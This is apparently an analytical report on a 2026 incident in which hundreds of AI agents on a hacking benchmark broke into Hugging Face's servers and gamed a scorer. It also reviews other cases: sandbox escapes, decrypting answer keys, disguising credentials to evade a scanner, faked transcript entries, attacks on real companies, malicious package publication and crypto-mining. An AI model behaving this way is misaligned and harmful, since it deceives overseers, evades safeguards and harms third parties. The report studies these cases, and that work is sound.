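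The sample also shows little about how the attack began, because these agents, about a seventh of the attackers, joined several hours after another agent had found the way in. The earlier agents seem to have been at least as interested in records. PHASEONE10841 first asked for a login because of a dataset of past attempts. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that logs from earlier attempts at its exact task could contain new ideas, even if all those attempts had failed.

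Still, METR's account explains why agents that could already produce the right answer kept going for days, which OpenAI's first account could not. OpenAI has since moved closer to METR's account. Its 26 August summary still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but adds that reasoning about the scorer led many agents to continue the attack after they had the correct flag. In either case, the agents were trying to pass the test by an unintended route, but the difference matters for prevention, because keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would not have deterred an agent looking for information about the scorer.

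### What the investigators could check

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the team read date from 7 July or later. That period excluded the training runs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July. The agreed questions also didn't cover how the behavior had developed in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The team could not run the internal research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

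OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions.

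The evidence improved between visits. The first 285 or so transcripts, which OpenAI selected, covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. METR's team could find the exact action that produced each of 93 out of 100 randomly chosen messages, and it estimates that it now has slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. However, at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain entries that the agents faked. All the cases METR found were obvious tests, but it may have missed subtler ones.

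No team could have read so much text in six days, so METR left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the team could check only some of them. The agents made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading account. The count of 700 attackers and the percentages for motive depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts, while the count of about 1,200 agents on the board depends largely on a simple text search.

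## Did larger budgets and harder tasks make agents more likely to leave the task?

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched in July never used the main message board. OpenAI found that the board's discussions were overwhelmingly about tasks no model had ever solved, and that agents that did more reasoning were more likely to take part. The second finding is harder to interpret, because an agent that runs for longer has more time to stray, even if it is no more likely to do so in its last hour than in its first.

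### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's models had attempted ExploitGym many times before the incident, but 198 of its 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of them. According to OpenAI, these 198 tasks are 22 per cent of the benchmark but made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Suppose the agents discussed N different tasks. Then 0.93N of them came from the 198 never-solved tasks and 0.07N from the other 700. Dividing one share by the other cancels N:

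(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. OpenAI's wording suggests that it counted each task once. If so, N was at most 213, because 93 per cent of N cannot exceed the 198 never-solved tasks, and no more than about 15 of the other 700 tasks came up.

The 198 never-solved tasks probably include some that are possible but were too hard for any model so far. Even so, the benchmark developers' estimate for impossible tasks is higher, at 30 to 40 per cent, or about 270 to 360 tasks. One likely reason is that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so a model could pass by exploiting a different flaw in the same program. In the tests reported in *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 captured the flag on 210 tasks but used the intended flaw on only 120 of them.

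METR reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat through the package server usually had impossible tasks. PHASEONE10841, which started the main board, began by searching the server for source code or anything else that might help it cheat. It concluded that its task was impossible, and asked other agents for ideas, only about seven hours after discovering that it could write to the server. That conclusion explains why it asked for help, but not why it had started looking for a way to cheat.

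Missing files had led to similar behavior during training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent reasoned at length, then tried to break into the package server to get online. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database left a note on the server asking others to upload it. OpenAI found these cases by looking for misbehavior, so they do not show how many agents in the same position reported the problem instead.

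In the *ExploitGym* tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended their runs early after judging that the flaw could not be exploited. Opus 4.7 used an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed for each task. In a few other runs, agents reached the same judgment but searched for a new flaw instead of stopping. Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, possibly because Opus 4.7 stopped early.

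### More reasoning and more time to stray

OpenAI writes that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board. It gave agents a range of reasoning-token allowances, some far larger than its products offer. It also published a chart of how often agents running its internal research model, IM1, took part in the board at different levels of reasoning effort. The text does not include the rates or budgets.

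An increase like this does not show that agents become more likely to stray as they work, because the chance of having strayed at least once grows with the number of tokens used even if the risk per token stays constant. A hypothetical agent with a constant 1 per cent chance of straying in each million tokens has a 1 − 0.99^n chance of having strayed after n million tokens, which is about 10 per cent after 10 million tokens and 39 per cent after 50 million.

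Suppose instead that the chance of straying starts near zero and rises by 0.04 percentage points with each million tokens, reaching 2 per cent in the fiftieth million. After 50 million tokens, this agent is about as likely to have strayed as the first one, but more of its risk comes late in the run.

| Hypothetical run | Chance of straying at a constant rate | Chance of straying at a rising rate |
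|---|---|---|
| One run of 10 million tokens | 10% | 2% |
| One run of 50 million tokens | 39% | 40% |
| At least one of ten separate runs of 5 million tokens | 39% | 6% |

As the last row shows, replacing one long run with ten short ones doesn't improve safety if the rate is constant, but is much safer if the rate rises during a run and resets at the start of each new one.

There is some reason to expect agents to leave the task at a higher rate as a run goes on. OpenAI says that its agents "often turned to more out-of-bounds methods" over time. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* suggests that this is because an agent that has already tried a lot is more likely to have run out of permitted ideas and, with plenty of compute left and no penalty, has little reason not to try others. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published how far into their runs the agents were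 when they first strayed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from a change in the agents' behavior.

### What else differed between the agents

Agents with harder tasks tend to run for longer, because an agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, while one that can't may continue until its budget runs out. Suppose half of the agents have easy tasks, never stray and finish within 5 million tokens, while the other half have impossible tasks and a constant 1 per cent chance of straying per million tokens. The average rate among running agents is 0.5 per cent at first and 1 per cent once the easy tasks are finished, even though no agent has become more likely to stray.

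The same link could exaggerate the effect of difficulty. At a constant 1 per cent per million tokens, an agent that solves its task within a million tokens has a 1 per cent chance of straying, and one that works for 50 million has a 39 per cent chance. This 39-fold difference can't be compared directly with the ratio of 47, which counts tasks rather than agents, but it shows that run length alone can produce a very large gap, even if difficulty has no effect of its own.

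The date also mattered. On 8 July, an agent had to discover for itself that it could communicate with others, whereas an agent that started on 11 July could find a busy board with shared tools and an attack already in progress. METR found that agents arriving during the attack joined very quickly. A larger budget may therefore have mattered partly because it kept an agent running until there was an attack to join.

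It is also unclear whether "reasoning effort" in OpenAI's chart means the tokens an agent was allowed or the tokens it used. The technical report discusses allowances, but OpenAI's shorter account says the agents behind the incident "used an incredibly large amount of reasoning effort". If the chart counts tokens used, leaving the task could explain some of the higher reasoning effort, because agents used tokens to read the board and help one another.

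Allowances would avoid that problem only if OpenAI assigned them without regard to the task or the start date, and it has not said that it assigned them at random. An agent may also behave differently because it knows its budget. The agents that risked their own attempts to learn about the scorer often had little budget left, so a small remaining budget can encourage risky behavior too.

Agents used the board in very different ways. In the first hours, most messages were about finding valid solutions, though the agents were not supposed to work together. By 10 July, most were about tricking the scorer. METR can't tell from its transcripts what made an agent join, because they include only agents that used the board. OpenAI also has the transcripts of agents that didn't, so it is better placed to find out.

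### Making tasks impossible on purpose

Experimenters can separate some of these influences by deliberately creating impossible tasks. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a model to change the tests in two existing coding benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. In one version, they changed the expected result of a single test. In the other, they kept the original test and added another that required a different result, so a program could pass both only by cheating.

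The agents had instructions to follow the written description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to edit the tests, so an agent that passed must have cheated. For the software-repair tasks, Zhong and colleagues also checked that the original, correct repair failed the altered tests.

Most of the cheating was on these repair tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the 349 tasks when one test was wrong and on 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of 103 programming-contest problems with one wrong test. Some models edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer it required.

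All the altered tasks were impossible, so Zhong and colleagues could check whether the difficulty of the original task made a separate difference. On the repair tasks, agents cheated more often when the original was easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need time to understand a hard task even to cheat on it. The agents had at most 50 turns, so some with hard tasks may have run out before they found a way to cheat. OpenAI's agents could work for days, so such a limit would matter less for them. Still, the result is a reason to distinguish hard tasks from impossible ones, and OpenAI's 198 never-solved tasks probably include both.

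The experiment also tested letting agents submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. The average cheating rate on the contradictory repair tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent, and the pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent. This comes close to varying the budget on a fixed task, but agents also learned from the feedback that their honest attempts had failed, which could itself have encouraged cheating.

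The increase was also much smaller than it would be if every submission had the same, independent chance of involving cheating. If that chance were 33 per cent, 98 per cent of runs with ten submissions would include at least one cheat. Agents did not necessarily use all ten, but the gap is so large that there is probably another reason for it. Some combinations of model and task seem to lead to cheating almost immediately, and others hardly ever do, so an average rate per attempt poorly predicts what happens in a longer run. But none of these runs was nearly as long as those in July, so the experiment can't rule out a larger effect over several days.

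Changing the instructions had a much larger effect than allowing more attempts. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33 per cent of the problems under the strictest instructions.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. This reduced cheating on the contradictory repair tasks from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. The ordinary instructions already told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but the harness kept the run going after a failed submission. At least for the two OpenAI models, much of the cheating depended on agents being unable to end the run, as well as on the task being impossible.

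### Cheating on hard tasks in other evaluations

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. According to a secondary analysis, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), 16 per cent of successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

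That percentage shows that cheating is common among successful attempts at hard tasks, but it doesn't show that difficulty makes agents cheat more. Suppose an agent passes by cheating on 5 per cent of tasks, whatever their difficulty. If it also solves 80 per cent of easy tasks honestly, cheating accounts for about 6 per cent of its successes on them. If it solves only 25 per cent of hard tasks honestly, cheating accounts for about 17 per cent of its successes on those. The share nearly triples because honest successes are rarer, even though the agent cheats equally often. A fair comparison would measure the share of all attempts that involve cheating at each level of difficulty.

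AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran 475 hacking tests on each of five models, and all five tried to cheat. The tasks had clear rules and a defined route to the solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1 per cent, which would be 67 of its 475 runs. The attempts included shortcuts, workarounds and actions that the rules explicitly prohibited.

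These rates use all runs as the denominator, so they avoid the problem with counting only successes. But each model's overall rate combines tasks of different difficulty. To measure the effect of difficulty or budget, AISI would need to compare rates across tasks or across runs with different budgets.

### Comparing budgets on the same task

A more direct experiment would run the same model on the same tasks with randomly assigned budgets, and keep the agents from communicating. Researchers would record how many tokens each agent had used when it first broke a rule. For each interval of a million tokens, they would divide the number of agents that first broke a rule in that interval by the number that were still running and had not yet broken one.

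If this rate stayed flat on each task, longer runs would be enough to explain why agents with larger budgets stray more. If it rose, the agents' behavior or situation must be changing during the run. Comparing the first 10 million tokens of small-budget and large-budget runs would show whether knowing the budget affects how often agents stray. McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of one long run with ten short ones, described earlier, shows that such experiments are practical. Researchers could check the transcripts for rule-breaking as well as success.

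Another way to look for a change within a run is to restart it from different points. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* did this with o3, in runs where the model had looked at the source code of its test environment early on. The model cheated notably more often when restarted just after that step than when restarted just before it and free to choose a different action, so looking at the code had made later cheating more likely.

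This is evidence that something an agent does or learns during a run can make it more likely to leave the task. Reading the message board may have had a similar effect in July. METR had no access to IM1, so it could not test this by rerunning the agents from a point before they found the board.

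## Has the same pattern appeared with other models and tasks?

Since 2024, AI developers and evaluators have described several other agents that got past obstacles in ways nobody had requested. Most of these agents had no message board, and some were not doing hacking tasks. But a few of the best-known cases are less similar than they look, because one agent had instructions to escape from its sandbox and others attacked real companies while believing that everything they could reach was part of an exercise.

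### Taking the answer from somewhere else

The earliest of these cases also involved an impossible task. The *o1 system card*, OpenAI's report on its testing of the o1 models, describes a 2024 hacking exercise in which o1-preview, an early version of o1, had to break into a program and retrieve a flag. A bug in OpenAI's test setup had kept the program from starting. The model couldn't connect to it, so it explored the network and found that a configuration mistake gave it control over the programs on the host machine. It briefly tried to repair the broken program, and when that failed, it started a modified copy that revealed the flag.

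OpenAI allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt but did not publish how many this attempt took. It reported no harm and called the behavior benign, the kind of troubleshooting it expects from a model. It also saw "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model gained more access when its goal proved impossible and used that access to reach the goal. Instrumental convergence is the theory that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources. Both descriptions fit, because the model was doing ordinary troubleshooting when it restarted a crashed program, but it defeated the purpose of the test by restarting the program in a form that gave away the answer.

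According to OpenAI, most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found in these exercises were shortcuts the contest organizers had not foreseen. In one challenge, a simple technique worked where the organizers had expected an advanced one. Such a shortcut is harmless because the model still solves the puzzle it was given, but in the broken challenge the model took control of something outside the puzzle. OpenAI did not observe the same reward hacking when it later tested the finished o1, although it had also updated its evaluation methods by then.

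Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 as a team of agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that can be answered, but only with information that is very hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that in two of the tasks, the model concluded that its question came from a test, worked out which test it was and decrypted the answer key. It had started with an ordinary search, processing around 30 million tokens across dozens of platforms and twelve languages. This late change of approach fits the idea that agents stray more often as a run goes on, though two tasks can't establish such a trend.

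The harm in this case was a slightly inflated score. Anthropic later flagged 11 unintended solutions in its multi-agent results, blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems. The model still got eight right, so it could probably have solved most of the 11 as intended. Getting the other three wrong lowered its score from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

A closer parallel to what happened in July 2026 comes from OpenAI's internal use of the long-running model that disproved Erdős's conjecture. According to OpenAI, while working on a problem, the model found that other AI systems had submitted successful solutions. These were private, and it tried to get them from the system that evaluated the submissions. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised a login credential so the scanner wouldn't recognize it.

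This model was looking for a record of someone else's success, as were many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It told its user that it was getting round the scanner, unlike the agents that falsified records. OpenAI did not publish how long this took or whether the model obtained the solutions.

### Posting in public

The same long-running model also broke out of a sandbox when its main task had gone well. OpenAI was testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, the public model-training contest, and the model found a significant improvement. It had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions tell entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model tried to follow the contest's instructions, but the sandbox blocked outside connections. After an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and published its entry.

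Earlier models had given up on this step. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The leak did little harm because the result was useful research, but OpenAI could not undo it.

The conflict between the two sets of instructions can explain why the model set out to post on GitHub, but not why it tried to get around the block on outside connections. A person who had misread the instructions would probably have asked about the block and learned of the mistake.

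Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that this was also one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. If so, the speedrun, the private solutions and the July attack are not independent evidence, and they may reflect the unusual persistence of one model more than the behavior of agents in general.

Kahn and Forlini compare OpenAI's cases with one at Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a sandbox during safety testing and emailed a researcher. They do not mention that, according to Anthropic, a simulated user had told an early version of the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several public but hard-to-find websites, apparently to demonstrate its success. Anthropic does not say how many tokens or how much time this took.

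Anthropic's staff encountered clearer examples while using early versions of the model. A researcher asked one version to stop a single test job, and it shut down all similar jobs on the server, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. The model faced no obstacle in this case but chose a method that did far more than the researcher wanted. In other cases, early versions searched for login credentials or tried to give themselves more permissions. Anthropic is fairly confident that these were attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means rather than to reach a hidden goal.

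### Hacking tests that reached real targets

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a hacking test in which agents took action against real people. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI did 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges, where the goal was to break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

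The most serious unintended actions came from an agent running Claude Mythos 5, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve the code. The agent also messaged other people to try to get them or their AI tools to run its code. It left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

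One run with GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 actions. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agent used a login credential that another company's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside services. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet as part of a failed attack. The task required none of these actions.

The agents' instructions were part of the cause. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it notes that some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The scope was also ambiguous. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain how they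 could use the internet. AISI can't yet tell when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or whether it believed they were part of a fictional scenario.

False beliefs played a clearer role in tests run by the security company Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models attacked real organizations during capture-the-flag exercises. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The models therefore didn't have to break out of a sandbox, and at first they had good reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise.

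In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company and found a real one with the same name online. It broke in, took login credentials and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. An internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the company was real and stopped. OpenAI reports that in Irregular's tests, one of its models similarly attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

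Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. It planned to publish a malicious software package that it expected its fictional target to install. Publishing the package required an account, which required an email address. To get an email address, the model tried to get a phone number, and then money to pay for one. All its attempts to get money failed, but it eventually found a free email service and published the package.

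The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

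Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. This is convincing for as long as the models believed their targets were fictional. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which eventually recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but that never led it to stop. Anthropic attributes this to the model assuming that the real company was part of the challenge, but found this reasoning in only two of the four runs.

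### Cryptocurrency mining during training

ROME, an open-source agent model, is the hardest case to fit into the pattern. *Let It Flow* (2025), the model's technical report, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred, and when the developers checked the times against their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the project's chips to mine cryptocurrency.

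The mining diverted computing power from training and raised costs, though *Let It Flow* does not give an amount or the number of episodes. It says the prompts did not request these actions and the tasks did not require them. It still calls them "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but does not identify a goal that the mining would have served. The paper does not describe the agent's tasks in those episodes or its reasoning, so readers cannot tell whether the agent was gathering resources for a task or doing something unrelated. The case is good evidence that agents can cause costly side effects during training, but weak evidence that they do so in pursuit of a goal.

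### The cases compared

| Case | Goal | Obstacle | Unrequested action | Published effort | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, hacking exercise | Retrieve a flag | Target not running | Took control of the host's programs and started a modified target | None | None reported |
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp | Answer a question | Answer very hard to find | Identified the test and decrypted its answers | About 30 million tokens | Slightly inflated score |
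| OpenAI's long-running model, private solutions | Solve a problem | Hard problem, then a security scanner | Tried to obtain others' solutions | None | None reported |
| The same model, NanoGPT speedrun | Improve training and post the results internally | Block on outside connections | Broke out and posted publicly | One hour | Research result leaked |
| Mythos Preview, requested escape | Escape and message a researcher | None to the extra action | Posted its method publicly | None | Method exposed |
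| Mythos Preview, test jobs | Stop one job | None | Stopped other users' jobs too | None | Lost work |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Retrieve a flag | Hard task, sometimes apparently impossible | Targeted real people and a software project | None | None found |
| Opus 4.7 at Irregular | Retrieve a flag | Fictional target hard to reach | Continued after recognizing a real company | None | Credentials and data exposed |
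| Mythos 5 at Irregular | Retrieve a flag | No account for publishing a package | Published malicious software, believing it was in a simulation | None | Code ran on 15 systems, one company compromised |
| Research model at Irregular | Retrieve a flag | Fictional target unreachable | Broke into a real company, then stopped | About 9,000 targets scanned | One application compromised |
| ROME, training | Not described | Not described | Mined cryptocurrency and opened an outside connection | None | Computing power and money |

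In most of these cases, the agent was still working on its assigned task when it met an obstacle, and it could reach something its operators hadn't meant it to use. The operators had often helped create the situation through a broken target, conflicting instructions, a faulty prompt or an unnoticed internet connection. The July incident involved similar conditions, including impossible tasks and a shared package server.

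The amount of harm depended more on what the agent could access than on how ingenious it was. Opus 4.7 obtained a real company's data using basic methods. The much more elaborate campaign in AISI's test failed because a maintainer read the code and rejected it.

The cases are less informative about inference compute. Only the BrowseComp account gives a number of tokens, and no developer has published comparison runs with smaller budgets. The speedrun comes closest to a comparison, because earlier models stopped where the long-running model kept going. But that model may also have been better at finding weaknesses, so persistence alone may not explain its success.

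### Why a list of incidents cannot give a rate

For an incident to become public, it has to happen, someone has to notice it, and the organization responsible has to publish it. The expected number of published incidents is therefore:

runs × incidents per run × chance of detection × chance of publication

Suppose one company does a million runs with one incident per 100,000. It has ten incidents, notices half of them and publishes 60 per cent of those, which makes three. Another company does 10,000 runs with one incident per 100. It has 100 incidents, notices a tenth of them and publishes 30 per cent of those, which also makes three. The two companies would look the same on a list of published incidents, although the second company's incident rate is a thousand times as high.

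Incidents are also more likely to be detected when they leave visible signs. The NanoGPT entry appeared on a public website, and Mythos Preview emailed the researcher. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that models may also escape for other reasons without anyone finding out. Anthropic reports that when it detected Mythos Preview trying to get around restrictions in internal use, the attempts were never subtle. The model may not try to hide such attempts, or Anthropic's monitoring may miss the subtle ones.

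The Irregular incidents show that detection can take months. The earliest dated from April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review old transcripts. The two affected organizations it could reach had not noticed anything. The cluster of reports in July and August 2026 therefore reflects a search for such incidents as well as any change in the models.

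On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring internal access to its long-running model several weeks earlier. But agents running what Kahn and Forlini identify as the same model had been inside Hugging Face's systems just a week before the statement. OpenAI's statement may have been accurate, because it covered internal use and not the ExploitGym test, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the model had stopped breaking out.

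Developers also publish only some of the cases they know about. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use of Mythos Preview and described only some of them. Runs in which an agent met an obstacle and stopped rarely receive attention, though they are just as important for calculating how often agents respond to obstacles with unintended actions.

The number of incidents depends on how investigators count them. AISI's case could count as 19 actions, ten runs or one incident. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face usually counts as one incident, although about 700 agents took part.

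### Rates that developers and evaluators have published

A few sources report a percentage directly, or give the numbers of cases and runs needed to calculate one.

| What investigators counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview trying to get round network restrictions | Training episodes | About 0.05% |
| Mythos Preview succeeding in this | Training episodes | About 0.01% |
| Mythos Preview gaining extra access within its environment when blocked | Training episodes | About 0.2% |
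| Mythos Preview trying to get round restrictions in internal use | Completions | Under 0.01% |
| Opus 4.6 identifying BrowseComp and decrypting its answers | 1,266 tasks | 0.16% |
| Claude models breaking into real organizations | 141,006 evaluation runs | 0.004% |
| Mythos 5 taking unsanctioned action in AISI's test | 43 runs | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol taking unsanctioned action in AISI's test | 35 runs | 3% |

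The last two rates follow from AISI's figures. Ten runs contained unsanctioned actions, and one of them used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining nine used Mythos 5. The other five models had no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs.

Across all seven models, the rate in AISI's test was 8 per cent, nearly 2,000 times the rate calculated from Anthropic's counts. Most of this gap is probably because the two rates cover different things. All of AISI's agents had internet access, and AISI also counted failed attempts. Anthropic's rate includes only the six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which a Claude model broke into a real organization. Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs, but Anthropic does not say in how many the connection was open. If it was open in only a small share of them, the rate among those runs would be much higher.

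AISI's rates are also hard to generalize. Later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent. AISI also examined this test closely because it had set off an alarm, and an evaluation that sets off an alarm is likely to have a higher rate than a typical one. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior, which could show how unusual this one was.

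The training figures for Mythos Preview are based on the broadest sample. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. AI tools summarized them and flagged worrying behavior, and researchers reviewed summaries and related transcripts. In every network bypass Anthropic found, the model used its access only for the task. But an average over all episodes includes many in which the model had no reason to attempt a bypass. If a model met a relevant block in 1 per cent of episodes and tried to get past it in 5 per cent of those, the overall rate would also be 0.05 per cent. Anthropic says attempts were rare even where a bypass would have been feasible and useful, but it does not give a separate rate for those episodes.

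## Why would an agent seek access or resources that its goal does not mention?

An agent often has reason to get access or resources that would help it reach its goal. The invoice-repair agent described earlier needed a software library that its sandbox didn't contain. Suppose its chance of passing all forty tests is 5 per cent if it writes a substitute and 80 per cent if it downloads the library. Its instructions don't mention the network, but if it chooses the plan most likely to succeed, it will look for a way to get online.

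Long before such agents existed, researchers proposed that almost all advanced AI systems would share some of these intermediate steps. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully unless carefully designed, because all advanced systems would show certain "drives". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called a similar idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Both expected advanced systems to protect their existence and current goals, improve their abilities and acquire resources, whatever they were ultimately trying to do.

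### From ends to means

The argument has three premises:

- Premise 1: The agent has a goal and chooses the plan that it expects to serve that goal best.
- Premise 2: Some of the plans it can find include steps that don't achieve the goal themselves but make success more likely.
- Premise 3: Some of these steps, such as acquiring resources, help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
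- Conclusion: Agents with many different goals are likely to take these steps.

The invoice agent's planning and the missing library fully explain why it looks for a way online. Premise 3 matters when we don't know an agent's goal, because, if true, it would still let us predict something about what the agent will do.

Seeking one useful thing for one task is much narrower than seeking power in general, which would mean gathering access, money and computing capacity that could serve many purposes. Once the invoice agent has its library, it has no further reason to explore the network. The agents that sought internet access in July 2026 showed the narrower behavior, since they sought it to solve a test.

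Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so an advanced system might have a goal as odd as calculating the digits of pi. He argues that in many situations even this system would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate threats to itself.

Premise 1 is also an assumption. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimizing for them. For a single run, though, a weaker version of the premise is enough. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a language model is not particularly agentic by itself, but becomes part of an agentic system when a user supplies an objective and software carries out the model's plans. Such a system can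 look for missing files even if the model has no lasting desires.

### When a useful thing is worth pursuing

Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue these things because having them would be useful. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that this doesn't follow, because pursuing something has downsides and may fail. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind.

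Let V be the value of success by the agent's own standards, p₀ its chance of success without the extra resource, p₁ its chance if it goes after the resource, and c everything it gives up or risks by doing so. Going after the resource is worthwhile only if:

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

We can't infer c from the fact that a resource would be useful to have. Also, p₁ may not be higher than p₀, because the attempt to get the resource might fail and use up time.

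A large budget of inference compute can make c very small. An agent with millions of tokens left, and no other use for them, loses little by looking for a way to get online. Gallow warns against this kind of reasoning about a hypothetical superintelligence, because what an agent loses by acting depends on what it wants, so assuming that it loses little means assuming something about its desires. The warning applies less to an agent on a benchmark, whose goal is known, but it still applies somewhat. Claude Opus 4.7 often ended its ExploitGym runs early, so models evidently differ in how readily they use their remaining tokens.

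Agents can also have more than one goal. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Values like these increase c. An AI agent would have to get them from its training or instructions, and they would have to be strong enough to outweigh the gain. Many of the agents in July attacked Hugging Face even though they recognized that doing so was outside their task.

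### How much is enough

Even when a resource is worth pursuing, an agent may need only a little of it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, builds an objection on this point by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. The obvious answer is that the action makes success more likely than doing nothing would. But sometimes doing nothing is the best way to reach a goal, and on this definition doing nothing could never promote anything. Sharadin therefore compares each action with a specific alternative:

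P(goal | action) > P(goal | alternative)

Suppose the invoice agent has a third option, taking control of the whole network, which gives it the same 80 per cent chance of passing the tests as downloading the library. Downloading the library rather than writing a substitute promotes the agent's goal because it raises that chance from 5 to 80 per cent, but taking over the network rather than downloading the library doesn't raise it any further.

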